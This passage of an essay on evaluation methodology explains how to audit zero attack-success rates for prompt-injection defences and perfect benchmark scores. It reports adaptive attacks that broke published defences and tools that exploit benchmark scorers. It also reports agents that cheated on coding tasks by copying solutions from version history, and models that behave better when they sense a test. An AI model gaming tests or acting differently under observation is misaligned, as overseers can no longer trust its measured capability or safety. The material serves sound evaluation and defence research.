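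| None | 58% | 83% | 50% |
| Existing attack detector | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Filter on what tools return | 0% | 74% | 69% |
| Filters in both directions | 0% | 58% | 59% |

Both filter set-ups score zero, but the second costs the user far more completed tasks.

Developers often test a defence on the same kinds of attack that they used to tune it. DataSentinel, a detector of planted instructions, made no errors on the benchmark that its developers had built. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) reports that it missed 67% of a broader set of attacks. Wang, Zhang and Gu built both the broader benchmark and a rival detector, so their detector's score on that benchmark deserves the same suspicion. The best version of their detector also did worse on a benchmark they had not built, though the change was much smaller than DataSentinel's. It missed less than 0.1% of attacks on their own benchmark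 and 3.4% on AgentDojo.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in deployment. Järviniemi and colleagues left out GPT-6 Astra because of this concern. A positive control on an older model can't rule this out, since the older model may not notice the simulation. Testing the same model on versions of a scenario that differ only in realism would be more useful. If the failure rate rises with realism, a zero failure rate on the least realistic version shouldn't be used to predict behaviour in deployment.

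### Static and adaptive attacks

A test can pass every one of these checks and still use weak attacks. The filter that scored zero on AgentDojo was tested on 949 cases, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on its failure rate, if the cases are independent. But Bhagwatkar and colleagues took their perfect score as evidence that the benchmark's attacks were too weak, and called for tests with stronger ones.

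AgentDojo's standard attacks are static, meaning they are not tailored to the defence under test. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack until it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a strict standard for adaptive attacks. The attacker starts only when the defence is completely specified, and has to start again if the developer later changes it.

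The standard came from research on image classifiers. Attackers used gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer. Some defences made the gradients useless, so the usual attacks failed even though the classifiers were as easy to fool as before. Seven of the nine defences examined in 2018 relied on this effect, known as gradient masking.

To detect this problem, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a kind of positive control that tests whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate the defence. The test could have exposed weak evaluations of 11 out of 13 peer-reviewed defences that were later broken. Other researchers relied on a checklist of five warning signs of masked gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed that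 a defence can have none of these signs and still owe its results to masked gradients. Passing an audit therefore shouldn't end the search for faults.

Language model defences repeated this history. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence, they chose the automated method they thought most likely to work, gave it plenty of computing power and adapted it to the defence:

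| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
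| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the check |
| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's static attacks, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just fooled the judge. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who together beat the defence in every scenario. On a subset of scenarios where the two could be compared, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human attackers in 100%. A failed adaptive attack may therefore show only that that particular attacker wasn't good enough.

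These percentages measure something different from the ones they replaced, and part of the rise may come from extra tries rather than adaptation. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes, and that their figures don't rank the defences. The results refute the claim that these defences stop a determined attacker, but they don't show that a casual attacker would succeed nine times out of ten.

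A more recent comparison found a smaller gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published defences and recorded the highest attack success rate against each one. On a small Qwen model, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

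The two Qwen figures come from different cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones on only 40, because they were expensive. They chose those 40 from cases where a simple attack had already worked on the undefended model. This selection could explain much of the gap. If half of the 420 cases were vulnerable in this way and all the static successes were among them, the static rate on vulnerable cases would be about 43%, slightly higher than the adaptive rate. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would test this explanation. The small sample also makes each defence's figure imprecise. For example, 20 successes in 40 cases give a Wilson interval of 35% to 65%.

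New attacks can show that a zero failure rate was misleading, even if nobody adapts them to the target. The email competition produced about 208,000 different attack prompts, and Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from it on models that had not taken part. GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2% of the time on older tests of agents, but failed on 22.8% of the replayed attacks. The failure rate of a version of MetaSecAlign rose from under 5% to 32%. The older tests used a few fixed templates, while the competition's attacks came from 839 people, many of whom wrote messages that looked like ordinary office email.

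Static tests are still useful because they take few resources to run, anyone can repeat them, and they can subject two systems to exactly the same attacks. Many real attackers copy known techniques, which is why Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are worth having. If no attack in a static test succeeds, the developer can publish the claim that the defence blocks that particular list of attacks.

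### Zeros that survived an adaptive attacker

Some defences with a failure rate of zero hold up under sustained attack. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a model's instructions and had another model try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and learned from the responses. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was an output filter, ordinary code that blocks any response containing text from the instructions. It let no leaks through in 15,000 attacks.

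A rule like this can stop every attack because the attacker can't influence it. Even if an attacker completely misleads the model, the code still compares the response with the same fixed text. A programmer can read the code and verify that it blocks any response containing an exact copy of a secret, and the trials only confirm that the code works as written.

Enforcing a defence in code isn't enough by itself. Deep and colleagues also tested a filter on incoming messages that used both fixed patterns and a model to detect attacks, and it failed after 39 rounds. An input filter has to catch attacks that can be phrased in endless ways, while the output filter only has to look for three secrets.

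The guarantee covers only what the rule describes. The scoring software counted a leak if the response contained a secret, the assistant's name or a run of at least seven words from the instructions. The filter blocked responses on nearly the same grounds, so almost nothing that counted as a leak could get through. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring software would miss a secret that the model had reworded or encoded. They also didn't test attacks that build up over several messages. The result of zero leaks is strong evidence that the filter stops word-for-word leaks in a single reply, but it doesn't show that the secrets were safe.

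Their controls show that the attacks could succeed. Without any defence, the model leaked everything within ten rounds. When they removed the filter from a combination of all the defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak. The worst of these scored 0.10 on a scale where each secret counts for 0.30, so none revealed a secret. In the combined defence, the filter's measured benefit was stopping leaks of the assistant's name or fragments of its instructions.

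The number of attacks is also unclear. Deep and colleagues report 15,000, but they describe three runs of 5,000 on each of two set-ups, which makes 30,000. The rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.02% for 15,000 attacks or 0.01% for 30,000, but it assumes independent trials, and these weren't independent because the attacker learned as it went. Two of the weaker defences protected the secrets for about 2,500 attacks and then leaked them in a single round. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends its products.

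The result for Progent is more modest. Progent checks every action that an agent tries to take against a list of permissions, so an agent that has fallen for an attack still can't do what the list forbids. Code enforces the list, but a language model writes and updates it. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack aimed at that model and ran the whole study three times:

| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
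|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Chat service | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better against Progent, on average, than the standard one. But Narisetty and colleagues didn't run the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, so readers can't tell whether Progent was strong or the attack was weak. The researchers think that disguising the attack to mislead the model that writes the permissions may also have made it less persuasive to the agent.

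Progent also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed under the standard attack, from 45% to 27%. Attack success fell proportionally much more, by about five sixths, so a general decline in the agent's ability to complete tasks is unlikely to explain all of the protection.

The study used one small model, one adaptive template and eight user tasks per setting. The three runs differed little, which suggests that the results are repeatable on the same tasks but doesn't show that they would hold on others. Narisetty and colleagues did not try attacks optimised with access to the model's internals, or attacks that use only actions the agent is allowed to take, which permissions can't block. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. They say their result is consistent with the idea that rules in code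 are harder to beat, but does not prove it.

In the second phase of the email competition, people also failed to beat the combination of all the defences on GPT-4o-mini. The attackers knew which defences they faced, had five weeks and could win prizes. In the first phase, about 17% of the teams that tried had beaten an earlier version of the combination in one of the hardest scenarios. The organisers then strengthened several defences and added a blocklist based on earlier attacks, so it isn't clear which change made the difference. They had tuned each of the original detectors to flag fewer than 5% of harmless messages, but the combination can block a larger share because any one detector can block an email.

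### Choosing which results to audit

Auditing perfect results can introduce bias if testers look for faults only when a result surprises them, because they will miss errors in the results they expected. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests, of which five wrongly make its defences look good and five wrongly make them look bad. If it investigates only the bad results, it will correct five errors and leave five, all in its favour. A critic who investigates only the good results will produce the opposite bias. In both cases, the overall record will be misleading even if every correction is sound.

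The remedy is to decide before testing which results will trigger an audit, and to apply the same triggers whichever side a result favours. Reasonable triggers include:

- a rate of exactly 0% or 100%;
- fewer flagged responses than the judge's false positive rate predicts;
- an attack that rarely succeeds on the undefended system;
- a large fall in completed tasks when the defence is on;
- a rate outside the range that the tester wrote down beforehand.

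Bad results need the same checks because they can be just as wrong. The filter that had scored zero on AgentDojo still let through 16% of attacks on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attributed the remaining attacks to the scoring, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a success, even if the tool does something harmless. The explanation is plausible, but it makes their own defence look better. The same flaw would inflate the 69% measured without the filter, so both results have to be rescored for a fair correction.

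Wang and colleagues report that, on the middle level of their benchmark, four simple defences flagged every harmless prompt and missed 88% to 99% of the attacks. Reversing the verdicts would turn each defence into a good detector, so anyone auditing this result should first check whether the labels were swapped, though the defences may really be that bad.

An audit needs a fixed end as well as a fixed start. A tester who keeps looking until the number improves makes the same mistake as one who keeps adding trials until the result is significant. It is better to list the checks in advance, run all of them, and publish the original figure next to the corrected one. The report should also include audits that find nothing, so that readers know how many results the testers examined.

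Fixed triggers still miss faulty tests that produce believable numbers. A broken test that reports 12% when everyone expects 10% will attract no attention. Auditing a random sample of ordinary results would catch some of these and show how often tests are broken. If two out of 40 randomly chosen tests are faulty, the estimate is 5%, with a Wilson interval from 1.4% to 16.5%. The next time a defence stops every attack, the tester could start from that estimate when setting the prior probability that the test is broken.

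## When a system gets every item right

A perfect score on a benchmark is ambiguous in the same way as an attack success rate of zero. The system may be able to do everything in the test, it may have had the answers, or the scorer may be giving points for something else. Adding items to a faulty test won't show which explanation is correct.

A false full score can arise in at least four ways:

- the training data contain the test items or near-duplicates of them;
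- the training data are more recent than the test data, so the system has learned things it could not know in real use;
- the system can reach the answers during the test, for instance in a file or on the web;
- the scorer relies on output that the system can alter.

Researchers speak of leakage when information about a test or its answers reaches the system, or its developers, before or during the test. Leakage of some items raises a score without making it perfect. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the items and can solve a share *a* of the rest, its expected score is

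*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*.

A model that can solve 60% of the items and has memorised half of them will score about 80%. It would reach 100% only if it had memorised every item it can't solve. A faulty scorer, or a file containing all the solutions, can affect every item. A score of 100% is therefore a reason to examine the scorer and the test environment as well as the training data.

### Malware detectors trained on the future

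Computer security researchers ran into these problems before language models were common. By 2018, published classifiers for Android malware had F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags), and its maximum is 1. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, tested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They varied the order of the data and the share of malware. When the share was the same in training and testing, the F1 scores were:

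| Training and test data | Share of malware | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from all three years | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Drawn from all three years | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–16 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The last row is the realistic one, because about 10% of Android apps are malicious and a detector in use can only learn from malware that already exists. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split almost always puts a relative of each test item into the training data. The detector is then tested on variants of programs it was trained on, but in use it would also face new families.

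The rows with 90% malware look good for a different reason. A program that called every app malicious would have 90% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.95. DREBIN's 0.94 is no better, and MaMaDroid's 0.96 is only slightly better. With 10% malware, the same program would have an F1 of only 0.18.

Correcting the faults also changed the ranking. MaMaDroid had the best published score of the three classifiers that Pendlebury and colleagues compared. It came last in the realistic setting, with an average F1 of 0.32 over 24 months, behind DREBIN (0.58) and a neural network (0.64).

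Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for such faults in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. They found that 73% had used data at least partly that would not be available in practice, a fault they call data snooping. They distinguish three forms:

- test snooping, in which developers use the test set for experiments before the final evaluation;
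- temporal snooping, in which they ignore the order of events, as in the malware studies;
- selective snooping, in which they clean the data using information from the whole set, for example by removing outliers.

Only the first requires anyone to look at the test results, and all three can happen by accident. Many papers didn't describe how they had split or processed the data, so the reviewers couldn't always tell whether any of the three had happened. When Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' authors, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid.

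Sampling bias was even more common, affecting 90% of the papers. In one experiment, the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores. DREBIN found 96.4% of the malware. When all the apps came from Google's store, it found 84.6%, so the share it missed was more than four times as large. One of the strongest signs of a harmless app had been the web address of Google's store, so DREBIN had partly learned to recognise where an app came from. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a reader who saw only the accuracy would have missed the problem.

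### Full marks without solving a task

In May 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues at Berkeley showed in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that many current benchmarks for AI agents have faults in the scorer or the test environment. They built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark in three stages. It first maps how the benchmark runs and where the scorer handles material that an agent can influence, then searches for known kinds of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit that aims for the highest possible score without doing the tasks, and runs it to confirm that the flaw is real. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

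BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total, covering programming, web browsing, desktop use and other work. It found 219 flaws, which fall into eight classes:

| Class | What is wrong | Benchmarks with this as a main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
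| Remote code execution | The scorer runs code that the agent supplied | 2 |
| Prompt injection of the judge | The agent's answer can contain instructions to a model that scores it | 0 |
| Weak string matching | Certain words earn points without a correct answer | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task | 1 |
| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer accepts results that the agent can alter | 4 |
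| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that it doesn't need | 0 |

On nine of the ten benchmarks, the exploits reached near-perfect scores without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task. There, the exploit covered every task in one part. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. Some benchmarks had two main flaws, but a single flaw that affects the whole benchmark is enough to produce a full score. Excessive permissions may do no harm on their own, but they can make another flaw easier to exploit.

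These results show that an agent could get a full score by cheating, not that any published score came from cheating. BenchJack was able to read the benchmark's code. A different project audited 1,968 tasks in five benchmarks and found that 16% could be exploited from the task description alone. The benchmarks differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that reading the code makes a large difference.

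Wang and colleagues cite a real case, IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real bugs in software projects. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version history. Excluding those answers lowers its score to about 61%, though it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

### Repairing the benchmarks

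BenchJack can also help fix a benchmark. In the repair loop, a second coding agent uses the working exploit and the list of flaws to patch the benchmark. BenchJack then audits the patched version from scratch. The loop ends when BenchJack finds no working exploit or when the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

One round of patches stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new ones, and only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. If the agent and the scorer run in the same environment, blocking one exploit leaves others available, so the developers have to separate the two.

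Wang and colleagues continued the loop on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, four benchmarks with better designs. Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. They had chosen these four because the first round had gone well, so the result doesn't apply to the other six. The zeros also come from a single automated attacker, and a better one might still exploit some tasks.

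### What agents did with the opportunity

An audit of the benchmark shows what an agent could do, but finding out what it did requires reading its runs. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, published in September 2026 by Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI, examined 3,810 runs that had passed a task, from five benchmarks and several generations of Anthropic and OpenAI models.

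A simple program first scanned each run for warning signs, such as searching the version history or contacting an outside website. A language model then read the run and classified the pass as legitimate or unearned. A second model argued the opposite case, and another model decided when the two disagreed. An unearned pass counted as a violation only if the run showed a specific way around the task, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade.

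The distinction matters because an agent can pass undeservedly without cheating. In one run, the agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file instead of the existing one the task required. The scorer was at fault for passing it. On the same benchmark, an agent committed a violation by fetching the original project's version of the file it had been asked to write and copying details from it.

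The published counts cover 3,391 passes, counting each task once per model. Of these, 196 (5.8%) involved a violation and another 117 (3.5%) were unearned for other reasons. SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of programming tasks, accounted for 138 of the 196 passes with violations. On the other four benchmarks, 2.0% of passes involved a violation.

Subtracting the unearned passes on SWE-bench Pro changes the scores drastically:

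| Model | Tasks passed | Violations | Other unearned passes | Legitimate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 52 of 70 (74%) | 39 | 0 | 13 (19%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 of 70 (51%) | 4 | 0 | 32 (46%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 of 104 (100%) | 2 | 29 | 73 (70%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 of 104 (100%) | 71 | 2 | 31 (30%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 of 104 (92%) | 0 | 4 | 92 (88%) |

Sol beats Astra and Fable 5 beats Fable 5.1 on raw scores, but both orders reverse when only legitimate passes count. The last column is a lower limit on what a model can do, because a model that copied a solution might have found one without copying. Most of the violations involved reading the solution in a project's version history.

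The table doesn't establish that the newest models are more honest. Luo and colleagues used existing runs and did not standardise access to the version history or the internet, so some models may have had fewer opportunities. They therefore regard the comparison as descriptive.

The two full scores in the table also need checking. The tasks were a stratified sample of the 731 public ones, and OpenAI reports a best pass rate of 80.3% on all 731. A model with that rate would pass 104 random tasks in a row about once in eight billion tries. Probably either the sample favours tasks that these models had already passed, or the runs were done under easier conditions. The share of passes that involved violations is therefore more informative than the pass rates.

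The automatic judges have only been checked against people on a small sample. Two of the researchers sorted 39 runs using the same three labels as the judges. They agreed with each other on 31 runs, and the judges' verdict matched theirs on all 31. By the rule for perfect results, the judges' error rate could still be as high as 9%. These 31 runs were also the easier cases, since the two people had agreed on them.

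Luo and colleagues then repaired three tasks and found that replaying the old exploit isn't enough to test a repair. On one task, the first repair blocked the recorded route to the answer but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere. The replay failed, as intended, but an agent found the copy in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed the copy, no agent reached the hidden material in a further round, and one passed legitimately. This is limited evidence that the repair is complete, because if one attempt in seven still reached the material, even eight attempts would all be clean 29% of the time.

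### Hidden cases and a separate scorer

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), from the company Mercor, shows that cheating can have little effect when the designers expect it. In it, 14 models each attempted 26 long engineering tasks eight times. Agents could test their work on provided cases, but a separate scorer, with its own clean copy of the checking code, graded it on hidden cases. Before accepting a task, the designers had agents try to raise their score without doing the work, sometimes with access to the scorer's code.

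Language models reviewed all 2,912 runs, and people checked every finding that counted. The review found 38 attempts to cheat (1.3% of runs). Attempts to alter the scorer never raised a score, and attempts to recover hidden answers failed. Thirty of the 38 runs had scored zero anyway, and Cole and colleagues set the other eight scores to zero. This lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points and didn't change the rankings. The reviewing models may have missed some attempts, so the true number may be higher.

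Agents can also get every visible item right without cheating and still do badly on hidden ones. On a task about detecting faults in machine bearings, every submission scored perfectly on the provided data but roughly 70 points lower on the hidden data, which the designers had deliberately taken from different machines. Across the 21 tasks with both visible and hidden scores, the average gap was 18 points. One software submission in seven passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden ones.

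The gap varies between models, so scoring only the provided cases can also rank them wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, and would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if only the provided cases had counted.

### The answer-key ceiling

Answer keys contain errors, and an honest solver should lose points for them. If a share *e* of the keys is wrong, and a solver answers a share *a* of the items correctly, its expected score is about

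*a* × (1 − *e*).

If 10 of the 200 answer keys in a multiple-choice test are wrong, a system that answers every item correctly should score 190, or 95%. To score 200, it has to choose the same wrong option as the key on all ten of those items. Someone guessing among four options would do that about once in a million tries, so access to the keys is a much more likely explanation for a perfect score.

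The ten faulty items are more useful than the other 190 for detecting memorisation. Even if a system's overall score is only 80%, a tester can compare its answers with the wrong keys. A system that works out its answers should match few of them, while one that has memorised the keys should match most.

A perfect score can have innocent explanations, which should be ruled out first. The system and the person who wrote the key may have made the same mistake, perhaps because both relied on the same faulty textbook. The key's error rate is also usually an estimate. If reviewers find 5 wrong keys in a random sample of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 89% to 98%. A scorer that accepts wrong answers can also let an honest system exceed the ceiling.

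A tester can also make tasks impossible on purpose. Luo and colleagues describe ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. No solution that follows the instructions can pass, so every pass is evidence that the agent exploited the test.

SWE-bench Verified is a real example of a benchmark with a ceiling. OpenAI released the set of 500 programming tasks in August 2024, and it became a standard measure for new models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that tasks or solutions had entered models' training data. OpenAI had also audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve. According to Useful Machines, a website on AI products, the audit found material problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those tasks. Some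 of the tests reject working solutions.

That is 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the whole set. An honest solver that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The real ceiling is less certain, because a solver can sometimes pass a flawed test by happening to choose the solution it requires, and the other 362 tasks may also have flaws. The 59.4% rate does not apply to those tasks, since tasks that a good model fails are more likely to be broken. Still, a score close to 100% on this benchmark would be better evidence of contamination than of skill.

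OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too. BenchJack and the Scale AI study give reasons to doubt that the whole rise came from better programming.

### High scores that may be earned

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which means it solved all but one of about 40. A high score isn't proof of a fault, and this one is probably genuine.

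A few months earlier, errors in the answer key would have made such a score suspicious. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the roughly 50 problems and removed another 7. If the old version would have marked correct answers to all 19 as wrong, an honest solver could have scored only about 60% on it. Epoch had already found one such error in January. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five model set-ups that gained credit for a problem when Epoch corrected a fault in the grader. After the June corrections, scores rose for all the models and their ranking stayed much the same, according to Digital Applied (2026). This would be expected if the errors had lowered every model's score. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version.

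It is natural to suspect leakage here, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch withholds the other 20. Even if all seven deleted problems were among the withheld ones, 13 withheld problems would remain. Astra missed only one problem in total, so if this arrangement has not changed, it must have solved at least 12 problems whose solutions Epoch had not given OpenAI.

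Earlier OpenAI models showed no advantage on the shared problems either. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the withheld ones, a difference that Epoch AI does not consider statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were withheld. The withheld problems are not completely secret, because their text, though not their solutions, passes through OpenAI's servers whenever Epoch tests an OpenAI model.

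This worry doesn't arise with problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, selected 68 open mathematical problems and required proofs that a computer could check. Astra solved two of them (3%). This result shows that a full score on one test predicts little about performance at the next level of difficulty. It doesn't cast doubt on the 97.6%, since open problems are much harder than ones with known answers.

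On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness (the software that presents the puzzles and runs the model) and 99.9% with another, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, says the second harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. Such features control how much of its earlier work a model can still use during a long task.

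Both figures can be correct. The 99.9% measures what Astra can do with software built for it, which is relevant to a customer who would use that software. The 62.7% can be compared with the scores of other models tested on the standard harness. Comparing the 99.9% with another model's standard score would overstate Astra's lead, because part of the difference comes from the harness. To find out how much, a tester would have to run the other model with an equally well-adapted harness.

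### Auditing a full score

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. If a check reveals a fault, the tester should fix it and start again, since the fix can create a new fault.

The tester can check the scoring with **an agent that does nothing**. It submits an empty answer, then the unchanged starting files, then the same fixed answer to every item. Each submission should get the score that the rules predict, usually close to zero. OWE-Bench includes the first two checks for every task. The third would have shown that a malware test with 90% malicious apps gives an F1 of 0.95 to an agent that labels every app malicious. If the agent gets full marks, the tester has learned in a few minutes that a perfect score requires no work. If it gets none, only the crudest faults are ruled out, because BenchJack's exploits required an agent that actively looked for a way around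 the tasks.

**Fresh or withheld items.** If the system memorised the old items, its score should fall on new ones of the same kind. The new items must be unpublished and more recent than its training data. If the system gets 59 out of 59 new items right, its true success rate is above 95%, at 95% confidence. If its score falls, it may have memorised the old items, or the new ones may be harder. For example, Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software, according to OpenAI, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Testing several models on both versions would help to separate the two explanations. If all their scores fall by a similar amount, difficulty is the likelier cause, though the models may all have trained on the same public material.

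Fresh items stay fresh only if developers never receive them. In July 2026, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme in which outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and developers submit models for testing (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the models itself and publishes the scores with a measure of their uncertainty. The first three tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme started with results from one model, so it can't yet check the perfect scores that developers report elsewhere. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, because the programme covers so few datasets and tasks.

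Withholding the test items prevents them from entering the training data, but it also makes errors in the answer key harder to find, because outsiders can't inspect the items. And if a developer can submit many versions of a model and see each score, the developer gradually learns about the test from the scores.

**Isolation of the scorer.** The scorer should run on a separate machine or in a separate environment, with its own copy of the tests, and accept only the files the task asks for from the agent. The tester can then ask a capable agent to raise the score without doing the work, as OWE-Bench's designers did. Hiding the scoring method may also help. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which o3 exploited the test in 30.4% of runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another. Agents could see the scoring function in the first benchmark, which is one possible reason for the difference.

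Someone has to read what the system did in at least a random sample of the runs that passed. If 6% of passes involve a violation, as in the Scale AI study, a sample of 50 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading works well for finding answers that an agent looked up during the test, because the search appears in the record. Memorised answers are hard to find this way, because they may leave no trace except a correct solution with little visible work. Testers have to detect those with new items or items whose answer key is wrong.

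In an independent rerun, another team runs the system without showing the first score to anyone who judges the results. The team should build the test environment from the written description, because a copy of the original would include any leaked files or scorer faults. It should also use new attempts instead of replaying old ones, and run the system on both the standard harness and the developer's own. If the second score is much lower, the two teams can swap one component at a time, such as the harness, the items or the scorer, until they find the one responsible for the difference.

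## What a report should contain

Another team can rerun a test only if the report describes it in enough detail, and readers need most of the same details to know what a failure rate covers. These details fit in a short table. The example below reports an invented prompt injection test of an email agent, in which the attacker's instructions are hidden in emails.

### A model report

| Item | Entry |
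|---|---|
| Claim | With the defence on, an attacker with ten attempts per goal reaches about 4.5% of goals like these |
| System | Agent version 3.2, default instructions and defence, temperature 1.0, tested 4–8 May |
| Success | The agent takes the action that the hidden instruction asks for |
| Goals | 200, drawn at random from 1,200 based on past incidents; none used to tune the defence |
| Attacker | A language model that had practised against this defence on 50 other goals; it wrote a new email for each attempt and saw no results during the test |
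| Attempts | 10 per goal, 2,000 in total |
| One-attempt rate | 24 of 2,000, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.6% to 2.6%; Wilson, adjusted for repeated goals) |
| Ten-attempt rate | 9 of 200 goals, or 4.5% (95% interval 2.4% to 8.3%; Wilson) |
| Judge | A language model marked 31 runs as successes, and people confirmed 24. It caught 97 of 100 known successes. People read 300 of the 1,969 unmarked runs, chosen at random, and found no missed successes |
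| Control: defence off | The same emails reached 131 of 200 goals and succeeded in 640 of 2,000 attempts |
| Control: no attack | The agent completed 176 of 200 ordinary tasks with the defence on and 182 with it off. The judge marked none of these runs as a success for the attacker |
| Exclusions | 12 runs that crashed before the agent opened the email, all repeated |
| Stopping rule | Goals and attempts fixed in advance; nobody saw results before the end |
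| Perfect results | No attack reached any of the 40 calendar goals. With the defence off, attacks reached 22 of them. The judge marked all five successes that testers inserted after the defence |

A paragraph under the table would explain how far the result goes:

> The defence cut the share of goals reached within ten attempts from 65.5% to 4.5%. The 24 successes came from nine goals, which had 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Even after the check of 300 unmarked runs, about 18 successes could have been missed, which would raise the one-attempt rate to 2.1%. The test did not include attackers who see the agent's replies or make hundreds of attempts.

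The list of successes per goal takes one line and lets readers check the first interval. If all 2,000 attempts had been independent, the interval would have been 0.8% to 1.8%, about half as wide. The exclusions belong in the report because 12 crashes is a large number compared with 24 successes. If the hidden instructions had caused the crashes and the developer had quietly dropped those runs, readers could not have known.

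Now suppose that the developer's website says only that the agent "blocks 100% of attacks". The developer could base this on the 40 calendar goals alone. From that line, a reader can't recover:

- how many attacks there were (after 20, the failure rate could still be 14%, and after 20,000 it could be 0.015%);
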